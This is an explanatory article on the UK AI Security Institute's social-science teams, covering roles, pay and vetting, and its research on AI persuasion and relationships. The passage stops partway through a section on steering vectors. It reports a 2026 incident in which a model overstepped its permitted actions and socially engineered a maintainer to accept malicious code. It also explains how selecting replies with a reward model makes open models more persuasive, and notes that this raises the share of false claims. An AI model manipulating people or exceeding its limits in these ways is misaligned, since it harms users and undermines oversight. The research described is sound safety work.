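# Social scientists and psychologists at the UK AI Security Institute: the jobs and the research on societal resilience and human influence

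## The institute and its teams that study people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. It grew out of a government taskforce, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park because, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, responsible action on the technology requires technical expertise at the heart of government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to AISI's note above *Why I joined AISI*, an essay by Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist at the time.

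The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026 it listed its main activities as testing leading systems before companies release them, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and researching solutions, partly through more than £15 million in grants to outsiders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its testing relies on the laboratories' goodwill. Research on users probably depends less on that goodwill, since much of it can use models already on sale.

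Two technical terms, "post-training" and "AI agent", come up constantly in this work. Companies first train a model on a very large body of text. Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves, and it largely determines whether a chatbot is warm or curt and how readily it flatters. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and the person who assigns the task may see only the result.

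### Why testing the model is not enough

AISI can measure some harms from a model's output alone, without recruiting participants. For its work on crime, AISI and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for criminal help, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting the auditors. The researchers reworded these requests to make a larger set, gave them to a variety of models and used a language model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies suggests weak refusal training. AISI describes the procedure in *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and acknowledges that it tests only whether a model complies in a single text exchange.

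Persuasion cannot be graded like this, because the same paragraph may persuade one reader and irritate the next. Time and setting also matter. A single friendly reply does no damage, but an attachment to a companion chatbot may take weeks to form. A wrong answer about a film is harmless, but the same error rate in the control room of an energy grid could do serious harm if the operator has stopped checking.

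AISI made a stronger version of this argument in *Navigating the uncharted* in July 2025. It wrote that the greatest risks from new technologies rarely come from the technology itself and emerge instead from how people deploy and adopt it. Its examples were all current: criminals using AI for more convincing fraud, chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm, and schools struggling with tools that undermine learning. These examples don't establish the general claim about technology, but they do support the narrower claim that some serious harms depend on the user and the setting, which is enough to justify studying users.

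AISI often measures effects on people with randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign participants to conditions by chance and compare the outcomes, so that researchers can attribute a difference to the condition. For example, AISI planned to study whether AI helps unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. If participants chose their own group instead of being assigned by chance, the more technically confident might all choose the AI, and their better scores would be weak evidence that the AI helped.

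The institute's interest in users predates its present teams. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, advertised for a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* to help lead studies of how people use AI systems, how much the systems add to their abilities and how using them affects people psychologically. The department called such experiments "a core part of our research".

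This work is connected to AISI's more familiar testing. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions. It used social engineering (manipulating a person to get past a technical barrier) to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The manipulation was part of the danger, and a test of coding skill alone would miss it.

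### The two remits

The 2025 agenda has six domains of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, Societal Resilience and Human Influence. Most of the social science is in the last two. AISI chose its domains by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced capabilities make it worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on solutions. Research on users therefore had to qualify as security research. AISI's argument for including it is largely about scale. It warns that AI able to manipulate large groups could create social instability, and that wide adoption could disrupt institutions.

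Societal Resilience was a new activity for 2025. Its starting point was ignorance: nobody had a clear picture of how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast adoption would go or how well British society would cope. The AI Security Institute proposed to track use by businesses, organisations and individuals, combining quantitative data with interviews, case studies and field observation. It gave priority to sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people meet AI without being able to control it or consent to it. The risks it wanted to model were these:

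- widespread overreliance on AI systems
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact
- danger to health or security from unreliable outputs
- economic instability from changes in the labour market
- risks to critical national infrastructure (energy or telecommunications, for instance) from AI built into core systems
- the effects of AI-generated content spread on a mass scale

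Mitigations were to follow once there was evidence to base them on. By July 2025 the team had narrowed its initial programme to four priority risks.

Human Influence concerns what happens between a person and an AI system. AISI's premise was that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, which may give the systems the capacity to manipulate or quietly steer them. The main method is the laboratory study with human participants, and the agenda has three parts. The first is overt persuasion, deception and manipulation. The second is parasocial relationships, which are one-sided emotional bonds with an AI system or virtual character that leave the user open to manipulation. The third is influence that users do not notice, exerted for commercial or political ends. People cannot report influence they have not noticed, so researchers have to compare the behaviour of people exposed to it with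 that of a similar group who were not.

In one study in the agenda, human and AI players play a social deduction game. A detective chats freely with a target and tries to work out the target's gender, while the target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. AISI built a chatbot that can take either role and made it as humanlike as it could. Over repeated rounds, the researchers can see how well the chatbot passes for human, reads intentions and misleads people, and whether some groups of people are easier to fool. The stakes are deliberately trivial so that participants come to no harm, but this is also a weakness, because success at bluffing about gender in a game may not predict success at extracting a bank password.

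AISI planned to go on to study persuasion by systems that use more than text, long-term use of models that encourage people to treat them as social partners, and whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. It also runs surveys. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

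The teams' remits differ mainly in what their methods can establish. A laboratory trial can show that a chatbot changed people's opinions, but not how many people encounter such a chatbot in ordinary life. Usage data and interviews can show how common a practice is, but they are much weaker evidence of its effects. The teams' subjects overlap, because emotional dependence on AI companions, one of the Societal Resilience team's four priorities, is hard to separate from the parasocial bonds in the Human Influence remit.

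### What the teams have called themselves

Job adverts use three names for these teams. One undated advert is for a Societal Impacts team under research director Professor Christopher Summerfield. It probably dates from February 2025 or earlier, because it uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute. The team's topics were AI assistance with crime, loss of trust in information, damage to psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering.

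By April 2025 AISI was also advertising for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* in a separate team. Summerfield led that team too, still as Societal Impacts Research Director, which suggests that Societal Impacts then covered more than one group. The May 2025 agenda has no Societal Impacts domain, but the name Human Influence appears in it. That name also appears in an advert for a *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence* that closed on 8 September, almost certainly in 2025.

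In May 2026 the Human Influence team advertised again, for a *Research Assistant*, with applications closing on 1 June. The list of topics had hardly changed, and ranged from persuasion and deception to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An advert for a *Research Engineer*, open until 21 June 2026, returned to the older team name, Societal Impacts, and listed the same four risk areas as the early advert under Summerfield. Its sample projects included a game between human and AI participants, which would suit Human Influence, and a pipeline to collect and analyse publicly available AI agents, which would suit Societal Resilience. In July AISI sought a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* for Societal Impacts, now describing the team's work in terms that match the Human Influence remit, as studying how frontier AI can influence "what people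 believe, decide, and do".

AISI announces no merger in these documents, and the later evidence doesn't fit one that retired the Human Influence name. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Human Influence as a department on its job board, with a vacancy for an engineering lead. In December it wrote of the Human Influence team's work over "the past two years", which goes back to about the time of the first Societal Impacts advert. Most likely, Societal Impacts has been both an umbrella term and another name for much the same group of people, and whoever wrote the June advert reused old text. The status of Societal Resilience is less clear. It had no heading on the October job board, but the board showed only eight openings, so the team may just not have been hiring. For applicants, the description of the work in an advert is a better guide than the team name.

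### Leadership and the reorganisation of 2026

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up the department the next day. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) described a merger with the business department and the return of digital policy to the culture department. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Huxiu also reported a warning from the technology industry that the upheaval would distract officials for at least a year. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government and found early expert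 reaction divided.

AISI's formal place in government is not entirely clear. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) called DSIT "now scrapped" in August, yet AISI's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, and the website's footer had not changed by the end of November. The transfer of AI strategy makes the Cabinet Office the natural new home, and the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September. But neither fact is a formal statement of who now runs the institute's budget and staff.

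AISI's leadership has changed almost completely. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a wider AI post in DSIT in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped to establish AISI, became director, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell provides some continuity. According to his official biography, he was head of safety at the original taskforce and later, as deputy director of AISI's Research Unit, set research strategy and led its technical teams. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November as the institute's directors.

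Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott would run a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created in the same reorganisation. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives her new roles as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce. AISI's findings therefore have at least two readers near the centre of government who already know the institute.

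By November 2026, AISI was describing Irving as its former chief scientist and the machine-learning professor Yarin Gal as its former research director. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) said he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research in California. He urged experienced researchers to apply for his job. In October, AISI used its job board to invite expressions of interest in a research director post.

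It is less certain who now directs the research on people. The adverts from early 2025 name Summerfield, but those from May, June and July 2026 don't name anyone. The July advert does mention a "research lead", who would set the team's objectives with the new adviser.

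## What the jobs ask for and who can get them

Most of AISI's jobs in research on people are for quantitative researchers, and a few are for engineers and for generalists who keep the projects running. Six adverts show the range of roles. The two oldest, both from before February 2025, are the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's advert for a behavioural-science post and the AI Safety Institute's for a *Research Scientist for Computational Social Science*. AISI later advertised for data and research scientists in Societal Resilience, a research assistant in Human Influence, and a research engineer and a strategy and delivery adviser in Societal Impacts.

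| Post | Duties | Main requirements | Level and pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, behavioural science (before February 2025) | Lead studies of how people use AI and how it affects them; prompt or fine-tune models | Record of leading experiments on people; publications; coding; research experience in AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research scientist, computational social science (before February 2025) | Analyse usage data from language models; design surveys; build statistical models | Graduate training, usually a PhD; advanced statistics; R, Python or similar | Not stated | At least 12 months, at least 4 days a week |
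| Data or research scientist, Societal Resilience (April 2025) | Find and combine data on AI adoption, use and incidents; present results to officials | Some or all of: research on AI adoption, strong coding, SQL and Python, work with large datasets | Levels 3–7, £65,000–£145,000 | Not stated |
| Research assistant, Human Influence (May 2026) | Help research scientists design and run studies | Bachelor's degree; experiments on people; Python or R; multilevel statistics; knowledge of how models are trained | Level 3, £65,000–£75,000 | Six months, full- or part-time |
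| Research engineer, Societal Impacts (June 2026) | Build experiments, data pipelines and model tests | Maintainable Python; experience in data engineering, machine learning or web development | Levels 3–7, £65,000–£145,000 | Not stated |
| Strategy and delivery adviser, Societal Impacts (July 2026) | Run projects, obtain ethical and legal approvals, help set priorities, brief government | No particular CV; ability to follow research closely | £44,620–£52,090 | Not stated |

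The early posts were for established researchers, and the behavioural scientist would also mentor or manage junior colleagues. The research assistant post is far more junior. AISI recommends it to recent master's graduates and early doctoral students who want a research career, and offers them the chance to be an author or lead author on papers. In early 2025, AISI also advertised Societal Impacts posts at every level of seniority.

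Some jobs for behavioural scientists are in teams without "human" or "societal" in their names. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute was recruiting a research scientist for the human behavioural research group inside its chemistry and biology team. The work included randomised trials of whether an AI model helps people perform laboratory tasks. A background in behavioural science or human–computer interaction counted as relevant experience, while a natural science background was only a bonus.

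AISI has not advertised an equivalent job for economists. Its research assistant and research engineer adverts list economics only as one of several desirable specialisms. The closest job was an AISI-funded post at LSE, *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment*, which closed on 1 March 2026. LSE wanted someone who had finished or nearly finished an economics PhD to build game-theoretic models of how to control AI systems that interact with each other and with people. The salary started at £43,277, well below AISI's lowest research band.

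### How the pay works

AISI pays researchers and engineers a base salary plus a technical allowance. Both come in the normal payslip, and staff can spend the allowance as they like. In the June 2026 advert, a Level 3 salary of £65,000 consisted of a £39,850 base and a £25,150 allowance. The adviser gets no technical allowance and starts at £44,620.

The split affects the pension because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary only. It would contribute about £11,500 a year for the Level 3 engineer and about £12,900 for the adviser, whose total pay is about £20,000 lower but whose base salary is higher.

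The advertised total pay for Level 3 did not change between April 2025 and June 2026. AISI raised the base salary from £35,720 in April 2025 to £37,150 in the May 2026 advert and £39,850 in June, but cut the allowance by the same amounts. A new recruit in June 2026 was therefore better off than one in April 2025 only by about £1,200 a year in pension contributions. The research assistant's pay is also given as an annual figure, so six months of full-time work pays £32,500 to £37,500 before tax.

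### Selection, vetting and nationality

Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short written statement, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The research assistant post carries a technical allowance, so its applicants probably go through this process. Non-technical applicants also have two to four interviews but no coding test, although AISI sometimes sets a presentation or another task. For the adviser post, AISI planned three interviews: one on experience and motivation, one combining a task with standard civil service questions, and one with senior leaders.

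Successful applicants need a criminal record check and baseline security clearance. AISI also has a "strong preference" for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Some posts need higher clearance, and the highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten years of residence.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or indefinite leave to remain. AISI doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that few people have done this kind of research and many of them are not British, whereas Britain has plenty of capable project managers.

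There are enough exceptions that applicants should ask about the particular post. The chemistry and biology job was for UK nationals only, although it was a research post. The AI Security Institute (AISI) restricted its earlier Human Influence residency to people who met the civil service rules, but told applicants lower down the same page that it might take any nationality. The adviser advert has the same contradiction, but its application form repeats the civil service list, so that list probably applies. A visa doesn't guarantee clearance either. Someone who has just moved to London may be eligible for a technical job but lack the two years' residence that AISI would prefer.

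### Getting in without machine learning

The research assistant post is a way into AI safety for people who have never trained a model, but applicants must understand how others train models and be able to code.

AISI asks for a much stronger technical background elsewhere. Its *Research Scientist, AISI* post, a general research job advertised in spring 2026 at £85,000 to £135,000, listed a strong background in machine learning, AI or a closely related field as essential. For the research assistant, AISI listed fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) and reinforcement learning as desirable. The earlier residency required experience of testing AI systems and of other AI safety projects, but by May 2026 this was only desirable. AISI also became more specific about experience with experiments on people, ideally wanting long-running or large online studies.

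Two invented applicants illustrate the cutoff for these jobs. One is an experimental psychologist with a master's degree who has run two online experiments, each with several hundred participants. She analyses her data in R using multilevel models, which are needed when, say, 500 people each rate 20 chatbot replies. The 10,000 ratings are not independent, because a generous rater tends to give every reply a higher score, so the model estimates the differences between raters separately from the differences between replies.

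She has the degree, experience with experiments and statistics, and at least some of the coding skills. She may lack knowledge of how companies train and test frontier models, and evidence that she cares about AI's effects on society. One project could supply both. She might test how people respond to a flattering and a neutral version of the same chatbot, and learn enough about post-training to explain how a company could end up selling the flattering one. The coding test is a bigger risk, because writing analysis scripts in R doesn't prepare her well for a general programming exercise.

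The other applicant is a sociologist with a doctorate who has interviewed sixty nurses about how they use AI on the ward. He can show more interest in AI's social effects than the psychologist can, and he probably communicates well. But he has run no experiments, writes no code and knows little statistics. AISI encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion, but experiments, coding and statistics make up most of the daily work, so he would be very unlikely to get the job. He could learn R and multilevel modelling in perhaps a year, but he would still lack experience running experiments.

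His skills fit AISI's published plans for Societal Resilience, which included interviews and field observation. But when AISI recruited for that team, it wanted "excellent quantitative and coding skills", especially in Python and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He can apply for the adviser post if he meets the nationality rules, but AISI warns applicants that they will not do research themselves.

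A web developer who has never trained a model can meet the experience requirement for the research engineer post, because AISI accepts web development or data engineering in place of machine-learning engineering. Applicants must still know enough machine learning to understand recent papers. They can't tell from a team's name which skills its jobs require. In December 2025 the Societal Resilience team was also recruiting for *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, a £115,000 post whose listed tools included PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

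### The argument over social scientists in AI safety

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made the best-known case for such careers in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), well before AISI existed. The paper starts from the idea that developers could teach an AI system what people want by asking people many questions and training the system on their answers. The training is only as good as the answers, and people are biased, busy and often ignorant of the subject. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. If honest arguments tend to win, debate could produce good answers to questions the judge couldn't have settled alone. But if the judge is weak, training would reward the system that is better at misleading them.

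Researchers therefore needed to find out how good people are at judging debates. AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead, with one debater instructed to lie. This was purely a social science experiment, so researchers could run it without a machine-learning background, but it was hard to design. In one informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question's meaning. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate. Irving and Askell thought experimental psychologists would be better than machine-learning researchers at foreseeing such problems, and they also named economics, political science and law as useful fields. When OpenAI announced the paper, *AI safety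 needs social scientists*, it said it was hiring full-time social science researchers.

Vael Gates replied in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, posted on 20 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their careers and money. Gates argued that readers had taken the 2019 title far too broadly. OpenAI had wanted people with roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science who could program and run large experiments, and Gates guessed that the whole field had "0-2 per year?" of these jobs. Gates had that training, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had spent years looking for such work. One applicant for a similar job at DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but included no questions about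 research on people. Gates advised most social scientists to consider technical research, policy, operations or building the AI safety community instead.

Gates called the post a "hot take" and highlighted a reviewer's objection that there may be few vacancies only because nobody has funded the work, not because it isn't needed. Comments on the post supported this objection. A lawyer and computer scientist who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government wrote that the sociologists on those teams had been "massively useful", but that newcomers struggled to find such openings without contacts. Another commenter expected governments to hire their own research teams.

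AISI has since done that. Between its launch in November 2023 and June 2026, it published at least seven adverts suited to quantitative social scientists, some of them for more than one post. Gates's upper figure implies about five posts across the entire field over the same period. Not every advert leads to a hire, and two of the seven were for six-month contracts, but the estimate now looks too low. Gates was right about the kind of person wanted. AISI recruits people who experiment on human subjects, program and know something about machine learning. None of its research adverts would suit Gates's example of someone with no prospects, a master's-level economist who had never programmed.

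The result is more mixed for Irving and Askell. AISI pays its social scientists on the same levels as its engineers, which is a serious commitment. But Irving became AISI's chief scientist, so the hiring is weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone else. The promise that no machine-learning background would be needed is also dated. It assumed AI systems were too weak to take part in the experiments, and AISI's researchers now study people talking to real models. Most of the jobs also concern a different problem. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether people can judge AI well enough to train it, while the Human Influence team mainly studies how AI affects people.

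Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss raised a different objection in *AI's social sciences deficit*, a 2019 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that cites Irving and Askell. They agreed that engineers need social scientists, but wanted them to use the full range of social science, including qualitative methods, not only the parts that produce numbers. Their complaint closely fits AISI's recruitment, since none of the adverts in the table requires interviewing or fieldwork. AISI has a reasonable defence, because a government deciding whether a model is too persuasive needs to know how much it persuades, and interviews can't measure that. But without interviews, AISI may miss harms when it decides what to measure. A survey covers only the harms its designers thought to ask about, and sixty conversations with nurses might reveal one that nobody had considered.

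### Vacancies and grants

AISI was not recruiting researchers in late November 2026. On 23 November its careers page listed no open technical roles, and the only vacancy was for a workplace technology engineer to look after the institute's office systems. The page did not include the Human Influence engineering lead job that was on the job board in October. It is worth signing up for email alerts on the job board, because AISI left the research assistant job open for only a short time and doesn't say when it will next hire one.

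Outside researchers can sometimes get AISI grants instead, and the topics have suited social scientists better than the job adverts have. All three of the relevant schemes are closed:

- **Systemic AI Safety Grants**, AISI's first grant scheme, funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt society and critical services.
- **The Challenge Fund** offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* notice lists societal resilience among its four subjects. The AI Security Institute (2025) set the closing date at 1 August 2025.
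- **The Alignment Project**, which AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities, gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

The Alignment Project continues the 2019 proposal most directly. Its cognitive-science strand, which AISI describes in *Cognitive Science*, takes its questions about human judges from Irving and Askell. The questions include whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident judges or let judges discuss an answer before rating it, and whether people given an AI assistant ignore its advice or follow it uncritically. AISI also wanted studies of people who check AI systems for sabotage. Nearly everything they read is harmless, so their attention drifts and they may miss the rare dangerous case.

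AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round and funded 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Economists did better here than in AISI's recruitment. The winners included Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. AISI promised a further round for summer 2026, but by August it said on its site *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

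## Experiments on how AI influences people

By the Human Influence team's definition, an AI system influences people when it leads them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the team's research, Gausen (2025) divides the ability to influence people into persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking. Persuasion means directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action. Deception means deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Relationship-seeking means encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Persuasion can be honest, so a high persuasion score is not in itself evidence of harm.

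### Why the team runs trials

Gausen lists five ways of measuring influence, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

- Refusal tests check whether a model agrees to influence users in ways that it should refuse.
- Simulated conversations pair the model with an automated "user" for several turns, so that researchers can see when manipulative behaviour appears.
- In red teaming, experts try to provoke the behaviour.
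- Usage monitoring analyses real chat logs after a model's release.
- Randomised trials put real people in conversation with AI systems under controlled conditions.

Refusal tests and simulated conversations are the most common methods because researchers can rerun them regularly. But a simulated user has no real opinion to change, and influence varies with the person and the setting, so the team prefers trials with real people, even though they are slower. The team's largest persuasion study appeared in *Science* almost seven months after its last participant took part, which is a long time in this field.

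### A persuasion trial, step by step

That study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 people (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) talked to 19 models about 707 political issues and gave a final opinion. Some accounts give the total as "over 76,000" or 77,000.

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, gave consent and received a randomly chosen political statement. They answered three questions rating their agreement with it from 0 to 100, then explained their view in writing. The researchers randomly assigned whether each participant would talk to a persuasive chatbot, which model it would use, whether it would be given any information about them and which of eight rhetorical strategies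 its instructions would contain.

Participants had to exchange between two and ten turns with the chatbot. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although they earned nothing extra for staying longer. Afterwards they rated the statement again, and the researchers explained the experiment to them.

The main statistical model is a simple regression:

$$\text{after}_i = a + \tau \cdot \text{treated}_i + b \cdot \text{before}_i + e_i$$

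Here $\text{before}_i$ and $\text{after}_i$ are person $i$'s ratings, $\text{treated}_i$ is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, $\tau$ is the persuasive effect, and $e_i$ is the error term. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but including people's first ratings makes the estimate more precise because they strongly predict the second ones. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, at somewhat different rates in different conditions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

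The study reports its results both in percentage points and as relative gains, which are easy to confuse. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 percentage points compared with the control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60. The second shift is 2.26 points larger, a relative gain of 27% (10.60 ÷ 8.34 ≈ 1.27). The 27% compares two average shifts and is not the share of people who changed their minds. An average shift of 10.60 points could come from everyone moving about 11 points, or from a fifth of people moving 53 points and the rest not moving.

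### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each change separately:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
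| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.50-point gap between them most likely comes from differences in post-training. That gap is larger than the 3.19 points the study's trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers' own form of post-training used a reward model, which they trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could do the same, and safeguards in commercial chatbots would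 not stop them. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely increased their effect.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people feared. Giving a model the participant's initial opinion, reasons, age, politics and other details never added more than one point of persuasion. Some well-known techniques from political psychology, including appeals to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than using no strategy. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

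Models that made more claims also made more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate when the instructions stressed facts, compared with 78% when they didn't. The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, because telling a model to invent information produced more false claims without making it more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

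Combining the most effective settings produced a shift of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Without the reward model, the newest commercial models in the study produced shifts of about 9 to 12 points. In the talk, Gausen gives 12 to 16 points for frontier models, which is closer to the 15.9-point maximum than to ordinary performance.

### Experts, donations and petitions

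*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

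The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as the debaters did. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is better evidence that information matters than the earlier correlation, although the restriction changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. The result also suggests that the AI wins because it types faster than any person could, not because it argues better. The conversations were also in text, which can't have suited the professional canvassers in the study, who normally talk to people face to face.

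AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and AI increased them by 21.3p. AI's effect was about three times as large, a difference of about 15p per person.

AI's effect on people's opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue changed opinions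 most but increased signing least. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, though with 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a chatbot could gain a campaign many signatures without changing anyone's mind.

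### Would it work outside a paid survey?

All these participants agreed to take part and were paid, whereas members of the public can end a conversation whenever they like. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to engage a critical bottleneck, since the long, factual conversations that are most persuasive may also be the hardest to get people to have.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't resolve this objection, because both groups consist of people who sign up for online studies. The later contest with human experts is somewhat reassuring, because AI kept a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. But none of those subgroups contained people who would refuse to talk to a chatbot about politics.

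How many people a campaign reaches probably matters more than any difference in how persuadable they are. If a campaign gets one voter in a hundred to have a conversation that shifts opinion by 12.9 points, average opinion in the electorate moves by 0.13 points, far too little to notice except in a very close vote.

The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the expert contest again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear, which is reasonable for the remaining 1.9 points but doesn't apply to the 11 points that faded.

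In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was little evidence of malicious AI persuasion on a large scale, but by 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Repeated contact could offset some of the fading in persuasive effects, but a trial with a single conversation can't measure that.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

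The team's main study of repeated contact with AI is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The usually quoted total of about 3,500 participants combines two trials. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

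The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more inclined to talk about "itself", and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They compared five strengths of the vector. Written instructions would have been less reliable, because a participant can override them by asking the model to act more like a friend. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

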